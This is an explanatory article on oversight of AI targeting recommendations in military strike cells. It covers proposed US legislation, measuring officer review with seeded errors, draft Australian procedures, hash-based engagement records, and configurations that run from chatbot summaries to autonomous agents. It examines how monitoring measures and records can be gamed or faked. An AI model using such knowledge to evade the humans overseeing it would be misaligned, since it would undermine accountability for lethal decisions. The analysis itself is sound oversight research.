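Schiff's bill deals most directly with the problem of settings. Engineers can describe a system as a set of operating states, such as "track only", "wait for approval" and "attack unless stopped". A table called a state transition matrix shows which states the system can move between. The bill would have testers examine new or revised states and evaluate any change to the table. An inspector could then look for an unexpected route from "wait for approval" to "attack unless stopped".

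Gillibrand's bill is the broadest for the strike cell's purposes because it would treat AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" application, even if the software isn't connected to a weapon. The approving official would have to make sure that the Pentagon had documented the software's intended uses and known limitations. But the official approves the whole application before its first use, so the approval can't show whether an officer checks a particular recommendation six months later.

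O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote in June that Kelly's amendment to the committee's draft would block the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain". The text of section 1647 is weaker than that because its duties to allow supervision and intervention have many exceptions.

None of these proposals had become law by late October 2026. On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill (BillTrack50, 2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards. The previous year's act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Officials could add some of these tests to that framework without waiting for Congress.

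### Measuring the officer's review

Software can log when an officer opens a file, which images the officer views, and when the officer approves or refuses the recommendation. This record is more useful for proving a poor review than a good one. If an officer approved a new target in five seconds without opening the drone footage, the officer did not really check it. But the record cannot show whether an officer who had the file open for ten minutes studied it or left the desk.

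The rate of refusals is also ambiguous. Two strike cells might both refuse 2 percent of recommendations, one because the software is accurate and the other because its officers miss most of the software's errors. Counting how often officers change a recommendation, for example by choosing a smaller bomb, helps but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

Seeded errors can separate the two cells. A tester adds recommendations that are known to be wrong and counts how many the officers catch. Airport security works in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If officers refuse only wrong recommendations, the calculation is simple:

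share refused = share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that officers catch

Suppose the officers in the first cell catch 8 of 10 seeded errors. Their 2 percent refusal rate then implies that 2.5 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong and that 0.5 percent are both wrong and approved. If the officers in the second cell catch only 2 of 10, the same refusal rate implies that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and that 8 percent are both wrong and approved, which is sixteen times the rate in the first cell.

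Ten seeded errors are too few for a reliable estimate. For testers to be 95 percent confident that an officer misses fewer than one error in 20, the officer would have to catch 59 seeded errors in a row. If one recommendation in 50 is seeded and the officer reviews 30 an hour, this would take about 98 hours of reviewing. Testers could get an answer sooner by pooling several officers' results, but a good average might hide one officer who approves everything.

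Seeding a live operation with deliberate errors is dangerous. Nobody is hurt if an airport screener misses a fictional gun, but if an officer approves a strike on a fictional launcher, the order might reach a drone unless the software blocks it every time. Exercises or recordings of past operations are safer, although officers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual. The seeded errors also need to resemble the software's real mistakes, because an officer who notices that a hospital in the middle of a city has been marked as a target may still miss a fuel truck misidentified at dusk.

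Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring such a test, but it provides only that testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. Kelly's bill would require the test director to publish benchmarks for "human-machine team performance", which could include the share of errors that officers catch.

Any of these measures will become less reliable if commanders turn it into a quota. Officers who must refuse 5 percent of recommendations can meet the quota by refusing some good ones. Officers held to a two-minute minimum might spend the time on another file. Seeded errors are harder to game, because the officer does not know which recommendations are false.

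### Five procedures a unit could try

A strike cell can improve its own records without a new law. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, offers five draft procedures for units to adapt. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who receive recommendations from AI.

The article describes a commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47 from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff spent 16 hours building the case, and the commander has met none of them. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the attack, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

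| Draft procedure | What the unit could record | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | The spoken exchange, or a signed checklist when time is short | Repeating a score does not test whether it is right |
| Staff flag recommendations from an ally, from unknown data or from a recently updated model | The flag and the extra documentation | The flag does not stop the attack, and may become routine |
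| A second person must approve riskier attacks | Both approvals | Both people may rely on the same summary |
| The legal officer asks five set questions | The answers | There may be too little time to answer them |
| The unit reviews attacks based on AI recommendations | The model, its confidence score and the evidence that staff checked | Refused recommendations may never reach the review |

The best of the legal questions is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". An officer who had only the software's summary would have to admit it to answer honestly. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds each, which is not enough to look at footage. The script would work better if staff answered most of it before the 90 seconds began.

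The spoken exchange could even make the officer less careful, because reading out an untested confidence score may make it sound more reliable than it is. A score of 0.94 should mean that about 6 in 100 such recommendations are wrong, but the officer can rely on that only if someone has compared the scores with results.

The author also suggests that Australia consider a new legal review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision support system. An inspector could easily check this by comparing the version in use with the version the lawyers reviewed. Reviewing every change could be expensive, so a force could limit the full review to models that perform noticeably worse or behave differently on a fixed set of test cases.

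### Could one state check another?

Arms control inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but they cannot tell much about how autonomous a drone is by looking at it, because the same aircraft may wait for approval in one setting and choose its own targets in another. A government would be reluctant to show its source code to a rival, and it could load different software after the inspectors left.

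Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2013 that states check engagements instead of weapons. States would keep a tamper-proof record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. If a state were later accused by another state of using an autonomous weapon, it could produce the record to show that a person had been in control.

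A cryptographic fingerprint makes it hard to alter such a record unnoticed. A program called a hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter produces a completely different string, and there is no practical way to recover the file from the string. A state could send the string to an international body soon after the attack and keep the file secret. If the body later asked for the file, it could run the same program on it and check whether the strings matched.

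The fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since the state sent the string, but not that the file was true when the fingerprint was made. A state could have an operator press "approve" on every recommendation without looking, invent an operator, or fail to record an attack. The country under attack would know when and where a bomb fell, so it could ask for the matching fingerprint, but it might not know which weapon was responsible.

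The method would work best between states that already want to reassure each other, such as allies that share a targeting system. Two states at war have much less reason to cooperate. The Geneva negotiators removed a reference to traceability from their September 2026 text, which suggests that a duty to keep such records would face strong opposition.

### Secrecy, speed and lost communications

Commanders have good reasons to keep targeting records secret, because a log could expose how a sensor works, which informant supplied a location or what the force plans to attack next. Officials cleared to see secret information could still inspect the records. Kelly's bill would give congressional defence committees classified briefings on incidents at least twice a year, and the test director's staff already handle secret information. Within one country, the strike cell could also send fingerprints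 of its files to the test director every hour and hand over the files only for an investigation.

These replies solve only part of the problem. The test director works for the Pentagon, and members of Congress may learn only what officials choose to include in a briefing. Citizens would have to trust both, because neither can tell the public what they found.

The need for speed is a weaker objection to keeping records than to requiring more approvals. Software can log an officer's actions without taking the officer's time, and investigators can study the log after the battle. A second review or a new authorisation takes time, which may let a launcher escape. The commander can reduce the delay by preparing approvals in advance, as US doctrine recommends for time-sensitive targets. Missile defence needs more freedom, and Kelly's bill would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats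 if their design keeps human supervision.

Lost communications create the hardest conflict, because a drone without its link cannot request a new decision, send its images or receive an order to stop. Schiff would forbid such a drone from selecting and attacking anything an authorised operator had not already selected. Testers could check this by cutting the link on a firing range and observing the drone. The Pentagon had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons from 2012 to 2023.

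The military objection to this limit is that an enemy could protect new targets by jamming the drone's radio. That is true, and it would be a real disadvantage against an enemy whose drones had no such limit. The drone could still attack the targets its operator had selected, and it could store its log on board until it returned. If the drone is a munition that destroys itself, the force would still have the launch order and the limits it had set, but investigators might never learn what the weapon hit.

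### Five configurations of the strike cell

The test results depend on how the strike cell sets up its software. The same planning program could appear in several rows of the table below if an administrator changed its permissions during the day.

| Configuration | Can it reach a weapon without a human act? | Limits to check | Records to inspect | Measures of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot summarises reports | No | None on weapons | Questions, source reports and answers | Seeded errors in the summaries |
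| A program ranks the 40 files | No, if no drone takes orders from the list | Number of recommendations per reviewer | The whole list, including low-ranked files; the weights or model version | Seeded errors; how many low-ranked files staff open |
| A program drafts orders and the officer approves each one | No, while the approval step is on | Target, weapon, area, time and expected civilian harm for each order | Changes to settings; times of approvals and orders | Time per decision, refusals, changes and seeded errors |
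| A program moves drones among the 8 approved targets | Yes, within the approvals | The same limits, plus the number of attacks and total expected civilian harm | Every change of plan and the data behind it | Only the original approvals and any changes sent back to the officer |
| An agent chooses targets, assigns weapons and releases them | Yes | Types of target, area, duration and number of attacks | All inputs and actions, images before each attack, and the decision to activate the agent | No approvals of single attacks to measure; only the activation and any interventions |
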